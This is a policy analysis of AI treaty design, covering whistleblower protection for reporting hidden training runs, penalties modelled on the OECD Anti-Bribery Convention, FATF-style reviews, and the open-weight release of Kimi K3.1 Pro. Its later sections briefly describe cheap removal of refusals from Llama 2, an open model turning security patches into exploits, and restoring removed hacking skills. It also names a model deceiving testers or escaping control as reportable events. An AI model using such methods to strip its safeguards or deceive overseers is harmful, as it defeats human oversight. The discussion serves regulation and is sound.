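US senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. As of June 2026, the bill had not left committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). If it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

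The bill has gaps too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could fail to protect evaluators a developer hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap would matter in California, where state law imposes most of a developer's specific AI duties.

### A contractor reports a hidden run

Suppose a French developer trains a model in country X, which has no whistleblower law. The developer's subsidiary owns the data centre, and a local firm maintains it. One of the firm's technicians notices that 50,000 chips have been running at full power for two months, and a manager tells her to leave the chips out of the log. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they have done about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, which they would have passed on the sixth day.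 The developer plans to sell the model in the EU and hasn't notified the Commission.

The technician can report this to the AI Office, whose inbox is open to people with a professional connection to a developer, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. She sends her meter readings anonymously, but only three people had access to them, so the developer works out who she is. Her employer dismisses her and sues her for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

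She probably has no protection, because her contract is under the law of X and, as Koivula and Koch explain, EU law must govern the working relationship. Similarly, American workers can use the AI Office's inbox, but the Office can't protect them from retaliation, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes. Even if the parent company were Californian, SB 53 wouldn't cover her, because she isn't the developer's employee.

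France is the state best able to help, because it has jurisdiction over the parent company. A treaty could require France to hold the developer responsible when its subsidiaries or contractors punish someone for reporting it. A French court could then order the developer to pay the technician's lost wages and legal costs, unless the developer proved it had no part in her dismissal.

The maintenance firm might have dismissed her on its own initiative because it feared losing the developer as a client. It would be unfair to blame the developer for that, but the law could require developers to ban retaliation in their supply contracts. The firm would then risk losing the developer's business if it dismissed her.

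France couldn't make the firm rehire her or stop the lawsuit in X. If X joined the treaty, its statute would have to make the non-disclosure agreement unenforceable. If X stayed out, she might have compensation but no job, and if X prosecuted her, she would need something like the asylum the MIRI draft offers.

### The minimum clause

The right-hand column below is an inference from these laws and from the technician's case.

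| | EU Directive | SB 53 | Minimum for an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of the matter through work, including contractors, outside evaluators and former staff, in any country |
| What | Breaches of listed EU laws | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | Breaches of the implementing law, and serious dangers that break no law |
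| Evidence | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief |
| Recipients | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies, sometimes the public | Employer, Attorney General, federal authorities | Employer, treaty body, and authorities where the developer or the chips are; the public as a last resort |
| Secrecy agreements | Can't waive the right to report | Developer can't use them to prevent a protected report | Void for protected reports, including terms that take away equity |

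Protecting reports to foreign authorities is the most contentious part, as it is in the MIRI draft, which protects reports to any treaty party. The narrower list in the table would let the technician in X report to French authorities, but an engineer in San Francisco could report to Chinese authorities only if the developer or its chips were in China. The engineer could still report to the treaty body, where Chinese officials might work, so its staff would need secrecy rules like those for inspectors.

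Companies could object that "serious dangers" is vague, and that employees who just dislike the company's strategy will claim protection. SB 53 addresses this with its casualty figures, but an engineer who sees a model deceive its testers can't calculate how many people it might kill. A better rule would list types of event, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping to design a pathogen, and require the report to give specific facts. That rule would not protect an employee who only argues that the company should stop building AI. The Directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports.

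### Trade secrets and state secrets

The Directive lets a whistleblower disclose a trade secret if she reasonably believes that doing so is necessary to reveal a breach. For AI, this condition would usually allow someone to disclose a training run's location, dates and size, or a test result, but not to copy the weights. An authority that needs to see code can inspect it on the company's premises. The authority may use a trade secret it receives only to follow up the report. The Directive doesn't excuse a separate crime committed to get the evidence, such as hacking a colleague's account.

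State secrets are harder to reconcile with a treaty. The Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the Commission found problems with the way about half the member states had applied the security exceptions. Some exclude all information related to national security, even in fields that the Directive covers. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Developers increasingly work for defence ministries, so a government could remove protection from everyone who knew about a training run by classifying it.

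A treaty could require each state to appoint an official with security clearance from outside the ministry that runs the project to receive classified reports. American intelligence staff can already take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. But in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president for weeks after the deadline.

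To expose such delays, the law could require the official to tell the treaty body if a report is still unresolved after 30 days, without revealing what it said. Other parties could then ask for an explanation or an inspection. A government determined to hide a military training run could still order the official to keep quiet, and no state is likely to let its staff give classified files to a rival.

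## The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention: dissuasive penalties and peer review

Employees and inspectors can expose a hidden training run, but the developer still profits if the fine is smaller than the gain. Anti-bribery law had to address the same problem in many countries at once. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* in 1997. It requires each party to make it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. The United States had banned such bribes in 1977, and its companies complained of losing contracts to rivals from countries that still allowed them. A country that regulates frontier AI alone has a similar worry. The convention took effect in 1999 and had 46 parties by 2025.

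### What the three words require

Article 3 calls for penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The EU's highest court had set the same test in *Commission v Greece* (1989). Traders had passed off Yugoslav maize as Greek to avoid an EU import levy, and Greece had punished nobody. The court held that Greece could choose the penalty, since EU law specified none, but that it had to meet the three conditions and resemble the penalties for similar breaches of Greek law. Greek authorities also had to pursue breaches of EU law as diligently as breaches of national law.

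The convention requires penalties for bribing foreign officials to be comparable to those for bribing a country's own officials. Few countries have an existing AI offence that could serve as a similar benchmark, so an AI treaty would have to name another, such as the penalty for running a nuclear plant without a licence.

The European Commission's *Reinforcing sanctioning regimes in the financial services sector* (2010) defines penalties as effective if they can ensure compliance, and as proportionate if they reflect the gravity of the breach and go no further than necessary. It defines dissuasive penalties as those serious enough to deter the offender from repeating the breach and others from committing it.

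Juliane Kokott, an advocate general whose opinions do not bind the EU court, argued that time limits must not be so short that a penalty hardly ever applies (European Court of Justice, *Advocate General Kokott considers that a more lenient criminal law* (2004)). The case concerned Italy's easing of its law on false accounting while Silvio Berlusconi faced charges. In the same opinion, she wrote that a state choosing between equally suitable penalties must take the least onerous (quoted in *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive*). The judges did not follow her in that case (*Casenote* (2019)).

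Advocate General Kokott returned to the subject in *Taricco and Others* (2015), a European Court of Justice case about a tax fraud in which the Italian time limits were likely to expire before a final judgment. She argued that offenders must fear the penalty in fact and not just in theory. This time the court largely agreed, but in 2017 it allowed Italian judges to keep the time limits where setting them aside would make criminal law retroactive or too uncertain. Legislators therefore can't rely on courts to repair a weak statute afterwards. A secret training run might come to light only when an engineer changes jobs five years later, so an AI statute should start the time limit when the authority learns of the run.

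Proportionality also requires a lighter penalty for giving notice late than for concealing a training run. Another advocate general, Eleanor Sharpston, thought it disproportionate to punish a failure to give notice as severely as a breach of the main rules. But an AI developer may fail to give notice in order to hide such a breach, so intent should decide which penalty applies.

### Companies and functional equivalence

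Article 2 requires parties to make companies liable for bribery. However, the OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) explain that a country whose legal system has no criminal liability for companies need not introduce it. Its non-criminal sanctions must then be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The aim is "functional equivalence", which means that different legal methods should produce the same result.

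In 2008 Munich prosecutors used administrative law to take €395 million from the engineering company Siemens over bribes paid abroad. The maximum fine was €1 million, so nearly all of the total was confiscated profits. OECD reviewers later criticised the low maximum, and Germany raised it to €10 million in 2013.

A party can word the offence as it likes, provided that prosecutors don't have to prove anything beyond what the convention's definition requires. An AI treaty could use the same test. If the treaty banned unauthorized training runs, a national statute that punished them only when the resulting model proved dangerous would fail the test, because prosecutors would have to prove the danger as well as the unauthorized run.

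The convention also makes extradition easier. Countries that require double criminality must treat that requirement as met whenever the act falls within the convention's definition of bribery. Prison terms must be long enough to allow extradition, which in effect sets a rough minimum sentence without specifying a length.

Article 8 adds a separate offence of keeping false accounts to pay or hide bribes. The OECD notes that this offence usually occurs in the company's home country even if the bribe was paid elsewhere, so it can fill gaps in the convention's reach. For AI, the equivalent would be falsifying computation records. A prosecutor in the developer's home country could prove the records were false without getting evidence from a data centre abroad.

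### What AI laws charge

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of SB 53, large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Three business groups still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

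They have a point about clerical slips, though a court can set a lower amount for those. The $1 million maximum looks small for anything worse. A developer counts as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

The penalty clause also leaves out smaller developers. Those that train above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to report.

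Large developers can face the penalty for missing or false documents, unreported incidents, or failure to follow their own published safety framework. Causing an incident is not itself a violation, so the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face break-in, cites only general laws. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how many violations the court counted.

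SB 53's penalty clause leaves unclear whether a report that is thirty days late is one violation or thirty. The AI Kill Switch bill in the US Congress would avoid this by setting fines for companies by the day.

New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version with limits of $10 million and $30 million. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, is the only one of these that rises with a company's turnover.

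### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model early, and has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught. If it cares only about money, it will break the rule unless the expected fine exceeds the gain:

0.2 × fine > $500 million, so the fine must exceed $2.5 billion

The European Commission made the same argument about banks in 2010, when it wrote that fines must be significantly higher than the potential benefit of a violation to offset the chance that it goes undetected.

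If the state also confiscates the $500 million from a developer it catches, the fine needs to exceed only $2 billion. Better detection can lower the required fine more than confiscation does. At a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, a fine of $1 billion is enough even without confiscation, so a state that spends more on inspectors can set a lower fine.

The last column below multiplies each maximum fine by 20 per cent.

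| Law | Maximum fine | Status | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | From January 2027 | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | From January 2027 | $600,000 |
| EU AI Act, developer with $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | In force | $240 million |

Even the EU could fine a developer $2.5 billion only if its turnover exceeded $83 billion. The American penalties are too low to deter any commercially important breach by themselves, although bad publicity and lawsuits may add to their effect.

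The calculation also has limits. Nobody knows in advance what a three-month lead over a competitor is worth, and a developer that believes it is in a race for superintelligence may value it at more than any fine a court would impose. A fine can't take more than the company has. Kokott similarly argued that many of those involved in tax fraud have so little money that a fine hardly frightens them. An AI start-up with $300 million in the bank has little more to fear from a fine of $2.5 billion than from one of $300 million.

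### Stop orders, lost licences and personal liability

The OECD's commentaries list sanctions for companies besides fines, including exclusion from public contracts, a ban on certain business activities, court supervision, and winding up. An AI statute would need similar sanctions for developers that can't pay a fine or wouldn't be deterred by one.

A **stop order** requires the developer to halt a training run or withdraw a model. If the $500 million gain comes in evenly over a year and the authority discovers the breach after three months, withdrawing the model would deny the developer the remaining $375 million. The fine needed for deterrence would fall by the same amount, to $2.125 billion, so a large fine would still be necessary. The order's main value is that it removes the danger, which a fine does not. It also works on a company that can't pay a fine. The authority should be able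 to issue the order within hours, with a court hearing a few days later.

Revoking a developer's licence would be so disruptive that a regulator might prefer a narrower sanction, such as forbidding the developer to start any new training run above the compute threshold for six months. Compute operators would have to refuse it capacity for such runs, but its existing products would stay online. A frontier developer could fall behind its competitors in that time, so the ban may deter a rich company more than a fine would. It would be a weaker deterrent for a developer that could train in a country outside the treaty.

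Personal liability matters because the people who decide to break a rule rarely pay the company's fine. The European Commission wanted sanctions for both banks and their managers, because a manager who runs no personal risk may not be deterred and a bank has less reason to train its staff if only individuals are punished. Yet 15 member states had no power to remove managers in cases of market manipulation, and six couldn't withdraw a firm's authorization for market abuse.

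An AI statute could require a named executive to sign each declaration of a training run. Otherwise, the company could blame a junior engineer for a false figure. American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, and a wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. Under an AI statute, only people who knew the figure was false should face prison, since honest errors in counting FLOP are likely.

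### A minimum in figures or the formula alone

EU financial law shows that states required only to have "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions can set very different ones. Several directives contained this requirement by 2010. For a breach of the banking rules, the maximum fine was below €150,000 in seven member states, above €1 million in nine, and unlimited or variable in six. The number of sanctions states imposed in 2007 ranged from none to more than 100, and differed even among states with financial sectors of similar size. The European Commission warned that banks could choose where to set up based on these differences.

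The EU then set figures in its Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, which requires each member state to allow maximum fines on companies of at least €15 million or 15 per cent of annual turnover for insider dealing and market manipulation. A regulator can still fine a company €50,000 for a small breach, but no country can cap fines on banks at €200,000.

Governments have reasons to prefer the "proportionate and dissuasive" formula to a minimum fine set in the treaty. The formula fits any legal system, doesn't go out of date with inflation, and is quick to negotiate. A minimum fine can also become the norm if every legislature adopts only the minimum. But reviewers can easily check whether a law meets a set figure, whereas a state can defend almost any fine as "proportionate". Reviews are still needed with a set figure, because it doesn't show how often a state fines anyone.

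For AI, turnover alone is a poor measure, because a research company may have billions of dollars in funding and no sales. A treaty could keep the formula and require the maximum fine to be at least the highest of three amounts: a fixed sum, a percentage of worldwide turnover, and a multiple of the cost of the training run. No AI law uses the third. Renting 100,000 chips for 29 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $139 million, so an illustrative multiple of five would give roughly $700 million.

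### How the reviews work

Article 12 commits the parties to monitor one another through the OECD Working Group on Bribery. A country first answers a questionnaire about itself, and the group then examines it on the basis of a report. Officials from two other countries lead each examination. The government under review can dispute the findings but cannot veto them, and the OECD publishes the report.

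The reviews have gone through four phases:

1. **Text of the law.** The group compares the statute with the convention, article by article.
2. **Application.** Examiners visit the country and question prosecutors, companies, lawyers and journalists about whether the statute works.
3. **Enforcement.** From 2010, reviews concentrated on investigations, prosecutions and the penalties that courts imposed.
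4. **Follow-up.** Since 2016, reviews have dealt with recommendations that the country hasn't carried out and with its particular weaknesses.

Between phases, countries report back on their changes, usually within two years. The group can send an extra mission to a country that does too little, but it can't fine anyone. The EU court can fine states for weak enforcement as well as for passing required laws late. In 2005 it ordered France to pay €20 million, plus about €58 million for each further six months of delay, because France had rules against catching undersized fish but for years had rarely enforced them. The EU regulation, quoted on the legal database Lexploria, required proceedings that could take away the economic benefit of a breach.

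### Britain and the BAE inquiry

Article 5 forbids parties to let national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the suspect influence a bribery case. Prosecutors keep their discretion, but the commentaries require them to use it for professional rather than political reasons.

Britain tested Article 5 in December 2006, when its Serious Fraud Office dropped an inquiry into whether the arms maker BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials. Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. The government cited national security and said it had given no weight to commercial interests, although BAE was hoping to sell the Saudis 72 fighter jets. Article 5 doesn't mention national security, but it bars considering the effect on relations with another state, and the security risk came from damage to those relations. In 2008 the House of Lords, then the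 country's highest court, found the decision lawful under British law without ruling on what Article 5 meant.

The working group had been telling Britain since 1999 that its bribery statutes, the oldest from 1889, were inadequate. In October 2008 it warned in an unusually harsh report that business partners and development banks might need to take more care with British companies. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. Under section 7, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors no longer have to show that a senior manager knew about the bribe.

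The reviews probably helped bring about the new Act, but the scandal at home and an American investigation of BAE, which ended in a $400 million fine in 2010, also put pressure on ministers. The Saudi inquiry never reopened, and the Act came eleven years after the first criticism, a delay that would be far too long for AI.

Section 7 would suit an AI statute well. A developer would be liable if its staff or contractors carried out an unauthorized run for its benefit, unless it could show it had proper controls on its chips.

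### Uneven enforcement and the American pause

Enforcement has been uneven despite good laws. In 2022, the campaign group Transparency International rated only two of 47 exporting countries, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers against foreign bribery. It had rated seven countries as active enforcers in 2018.

The United States had been the most active enforcer, but on 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new investigations under its foreign bribery law. He said that excessive enforcement harmed the country's economic competitiveness, which is the kind of consideration Article 5 forbids. The administration could answer that it was setting general priorities, as every government does, and not interfering in a particular case. In March, Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint anti-corruption task force. In June, the Justice Department let enforcement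 resume under new guidelines, which direct prosecutors to consider whether a bribe caused identifiable American companies to lose business.

A government could suspend its AI law in the same way, by arguing that its developers must stay ahead of a rival country's. An AI treaty should therefore apply its version of Article 5 to general enforcement policy as well as to single cases. It should also require a state that suspends enforcement to tell the treaty body within days. Neither rule would stop a determined president, but the other parties would at least know that the United States was not enforcing its law, and could decide what to do about their own laws.

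### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, reviews laws against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It rates each country separately on technical compliance with 40 recommendations and on effectiveness, measured by 11 outcomes such as whether the country convicts money launderers and confiscates their profits. By the FATF's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but effectiveness lagged well behind.

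Three times a year the FATF also publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a "black list" of countries it considers high-risk. South Africa amended several laws in December 2022 to avoid the grey list, but was added two months later because it couldn't show enough investigations and prosecutions. It needed almost three years, until October 2025, to show that the laws worked and get off the list, much longer than the months it had taken to pass them.

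Being put on the FATF's grey list appears to reduce a country's capital inflows. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a developing or emerging economy was listed. The effect of listing is hard to separate from the other economic troubles that listed countries often have, and some studies of financial blacklists have found little effect. The loss comes from banks becoming more cautious about customers in a listed country, not from a penalty imposed by the FATF.

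The lists put less pressure on powerful countries. The FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies in 2016, but has never grey-listed it. A similar list for AI might influence a small country that hosts data centres for foreign developers, since chip sellers and cloud customers could become as cautious about listed countries as banks are. It would put less pressure on the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers.

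### What an AI review would rate

An AI treaty body could copy the FATF's separate ratings. The criteria below are inferred from the OECD and FATF reviews and from the duties a frontier AI statute would contain.

| Subject | Rating for the law | Rating for results |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Developers and compute operators must both report | Share of large clusters whose operators filed, and how many mismatches the authority investigated |
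| Incidents | Clear definition and a deadline in hours | Days from event to notice, and how often outsiders noticed first |
| Inspections | Fast route to a warrant | Hours from request to entry |
| Penalties | Maximum fine at or above the treaty minimum, stop orders, personal liability | Fines collected, and time taken to stop a run |
| Political interference | A ban modelled on Article 5 | Cases that the authority dropped, with its written reasons |

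A country with few cases is hard to rate, because its developers may be complying or its regulator may be missing violations. The European Commission faced the same uncertainty with states that had punished no bank for two years, and used activity in similar-sized markets as a clue. Reviewers of an AI treaty would have little to compare, because the world has only a handful of frontier developers, but they could test the regulator instead. With the government's consent, a compute operator could leave a large, harmless job out of its filings, and the reviewers would see how long the regulator took to notice.

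An AI treaty would need much more frequent reviews than the OECD Convention, which leaves several years between full reviews of a country. The treaty body could review the text of each statute before it takes effect, then review results every year in countries that host frontier developers or very large clusters. Countries with neither could go three or four years between reviews.

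## Kimi K3.1 Pro: releasing model weights under national law

Fines and stop orders work best while a developer can still switch its model off. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face. Anyone can download a copy, and neither Moonshot nor any government can recall the copies.

K3.1 Pro is close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that it led the open-weight models on 3 December with a score of 337 on an index of general capability, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months. Both figures compare only published models, and the leading companies may have had stronger unpublished ones.

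A ban in one country would have changed little. If China had blocked K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model on 3 December would still have scored at least 323, because Amazon had published the weights of its Ergo model two days earlier. A state that forbids release at home is therefore still exposed to any model released under the laws of the most permissive country with a capable developer.

Governments keep a little control after the weights are released because the model needs a lot of hardware to run. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of 18 H100 chips. The MIRI draft's register of clusters above 16 H100s would list many of the places that could run the model at a useful speed, and a government could order their operators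 to stop running it. But fewer chips would be needed with newer models that have more memory, and small AI models trained on K3.1 Pro's answers need far less memory.

### Which laws apply to Moonshot

The EU's AI Act probably applies to this release, because it covers developers anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, even free of charge. Its open-source exemption excuses a developer from writing technical documentation for authorities and business customers, and from appointing a representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

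Moonshot may not qualify for the exemption. Willison (2026) quotes the licence of the earlier Kimi K3, which requires model-hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement once group revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Under the Commission's guidelines, the exemption doesn't cover licences that demand separate commercial terms for particular uses. If K3.1 Pro's licence has the same clause, the model is open-weight but not open-source under the Act.

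It has probably passed the compute threshold too. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters active at once (about 104 billion here) and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The model would reach 10^25 FLOP at:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13, or 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens to train Kimi K2, a much smaller model, in 2025. K3.1 Pro is K3 with substantially more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and the computation for that training also counts. So Moonshot probably has to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could comply by closing its service and deleting its download page, but copies already downloaded would remain.

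The American state laws probably don't apply to K3.1 Pro. California's SB 53 has no open-source exemption and counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, but its duties start at 10^26 FLOP. K3.1 Pro would reach that threshold only with about 160 trillion training tokens or an equivalent amount of later training. Most of the duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses similar tests. Even a developer that met these tests would have to publish documents but wouldn't need permission to release the weights.

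SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would originally have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Open-source developers objected that they couldn't do this once others had the weights. The bill's sponsor then limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, which made compliance possible but removed most of the requirement's effect on open-weight models.

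The United States briefly had a federal rule on exporting model weights. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the January 2025 rule required licences for advanced models and covered weights made abroad with American chips, but exempted open models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a release like Moonshot's could have lifted the controls on an American company's weights. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

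*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. Even if the accusation is true, the 2025 rule, had it survived, would not have covered the weights once Moonshot published them.

### China's draft export controls

China is the country best placed to control the release of a Chinese model's weights, and in mid-2026 it considered doing so. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry consulted AI companies on limiting foreign downloads of weights while keeping online access open. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options went as far as keeping the most capable future models inside China.

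The draft that the ministry published on 16 October is much milder on open models. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The ministry's explanation, reported for Xinhua by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, treats the ways of offering a restricted model abroad differently:

- Access through an app, a website or an API is not a technology export.
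- Installing the model on computers abroad is an export and needs a licence, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud can get one automatically.
- Open-source release also gets an automatic licence, usually as soon as the company files.
- Technology that is already public falls outside the controls.

The draft can impose stricter requirements on a restricted release than on an open one, which is backwards for safety. A bank in Jakarta that installs a restricted model under contract may face a full review, even though the developer knows who the bank is, while publishing the weights to the whole world requires only a filing. The draft makes more sense as industrial policy, since the ministry says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem.

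Some bans in the draft could still affect open models. One covers technology for generating malicious code with AI. Another covers the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that writes exploits well would count as malicious-code technology. Depending on how strictly the ban is read, it could stop many releases or almost none.

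Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they export any listed technology, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). If K3.1 Pro contains any such technology, Moonshot had to register before 4 November. Moonshot probably had no other duty to notify a government before release, apart from the AI Act's notice to the Commission.

### What openness gives, and what it gives away

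Open weights reduce prices and dependence on one supplier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use through Moonshot as Claude Opus 5.5 does through Anthropic. Customers can also switch hosts and keep the same model. Seven providers were offering K3 on one marketplace around the time Moonshot released the model's weights.

Releasing the weights may most benefit countries with no frontier developer. A health ministry in Kenya could run K3.1 Pro on its own servers, including ones with Huawei chips, without sending patients' records abroad. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 worldwide for nineteen days. Nobody can suspend a downloaded model this way. That permanence worries regulators, but it also means the ministry could depend on the model.

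Released weights also let researchers study how a model works internally, retrain it, and repeat an old test on exactly the same version. They don't need the developer's permission, which matters most when their findings would embarrass the developer.

The best recent evidence for limits on releasing weights comes from cybersecurity. In October, researchers found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). A closed model might do the same, but its developer could notice the pattern and close the account, whereas the developer of a downloaded model can't see how it is used. The experiment doesn't show how often criminals do this.

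Moonshot tried to reduce this risk by removing hacking material from the training data. On its own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent, and a version trained with the hacking material solved 90.5 per cent. Removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the increase over K3. Someone with the weights and a collection of hacking examples could try to restore the lost capability.

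Removing a model's refusals is easier than adding to its knowledge. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed almost all refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models, using one chip and less than $200 per model. Doing the same to K3.1 Pro would cost more because it is far larger, but much less than training a new model.

These findings justify checks on models with dangerous skills, but not restrictions on open models in general, most of which are well behind the frontier.

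### Five possible clauses

No AI treaty sets a rule on publishing weights, so the clauses below are options rather than law.

| Clause | What it would have meant for K3.1 Pro | What it could prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | No duty | Nothing | Other states get no warning |
| Notice before release | A filing some 30 days before 4 November | Surprise, and some attacks that defenders have time to prepare for | A form and a short wait |
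| Testing before release | Tests with the safeguards removed | Release of a model that fails, if the authority can refuse | Weeks of expert work |
| Staged release | Months of online access before the weights | Harm that shows up during the first stage | Hosting capacity and later access |
| Prohibition above a threshold | No published weights | Permanent copies of the most capable models | Most of the benefits of openness |

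**Notice** would be the easiest requirement to agree on, because China's interim registration already collects similar information. A treaty would add a duty to pass the filing to the treaty body. Software companies could then use stronger closed models to look for flaws in their products before the release, though a month's notice is short for an industry that struggles to get updates to users.

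Testing has to cover what people will do with the model after its release. If the limit on Moonshot's test had been 85 per cent, the released K3.1 Pro would have passed, but the version with no skills removed would have failed. Testers should therefore try to restore the removed skills before they score the model. Developers will also argue that a release adds no danger when something similar is already available. Moonshot reports, for example, that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scores 85.7 per cent on the same test. If the authority accepted that argument every time, developers could use each release to justify a slightly stronger one, so the authority should measure against a fixed limit.

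A law could require **staged release**, in which a developer offers a model online for three or six months before publishing its weights. Moonshot did something similar by choice when it offered K3.1 Pro online for twelve days before publishing the weights. But a developer needs enough chips to serve everyone in the meantime, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights also have to stay on the developer's servers during the first stage. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and they leaked within about a week.

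**Prohibition** is the only clause that reliably prevents permanent copies of the weights, and only if every country with a capable developer adopts it. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have stopped the release of K3.1 Pro, but a threshold of 10^26 probably wouldn't have. A capability threshold would match the danger more closely, but governments would argue over the tests. China would also have to give up a policy it funds. Lawfare describes Chinese cities competing to subsidise AI developers and argues that American export controls and sanctions can't change those incentives.

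A treaty could require notice of every release above a compute threshold, as well as testing, and let regulators prohibit the release of a model that failed. These rules would not restrict most open models.

### Who answers for a modified copy

Suppose a company in Lyon trains K3.1 Pro further on hacking material and publishes the modified model, which a gang in another country then uses to attack a hospital. The gang has committed a crime, but the legal position of the Lyon company and of K3.1 Pro's developer is less clear.

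The Lyon company would probably stay below the Commission's cutoff for becoming a provider, which is one-third of the compute used to train the original model. If Moonshot used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP, and a harmful modification can use a tiny fraction of that. Moonshot's duties concern the model it released, so nobody would then have a developer's duties for the dangerous version.

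Chinese courts would base liability on fault. The Supreme People's Court has adopted this standard for generative AI software, so harm alone doesn't make a provider liable, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The official commentary adds that as AI becomes more autonomous, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care relative to users.

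An implementing law could divide responsibility by what each company could have prevented. Moonshot would be responsible for releasing a model without testing for foreseeable changes, such as the removal of refusals, but not for every later use, since it can't control the copies. The Lyon company would have to notify the authority before publishing a version of a covered model with weaker safeguards or new dangerous capabilities, however little computation it used. A firm that only improved the model's Swahili would not have to notify the authority.

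### Hosting platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services such as Hugging Face to act on reports of illegal content, but it forbids governments from requiring them to monitor everything they store. A duty to examine every upload would probably conflict with that ban. A narrower rule could require a platform to ask for proof of notice before it publishes a model above, say, a trillion parameters, since files of that size are rare and easy to spot. Smaller models would not be checked, so the rule could only supplement the developer's own duty.

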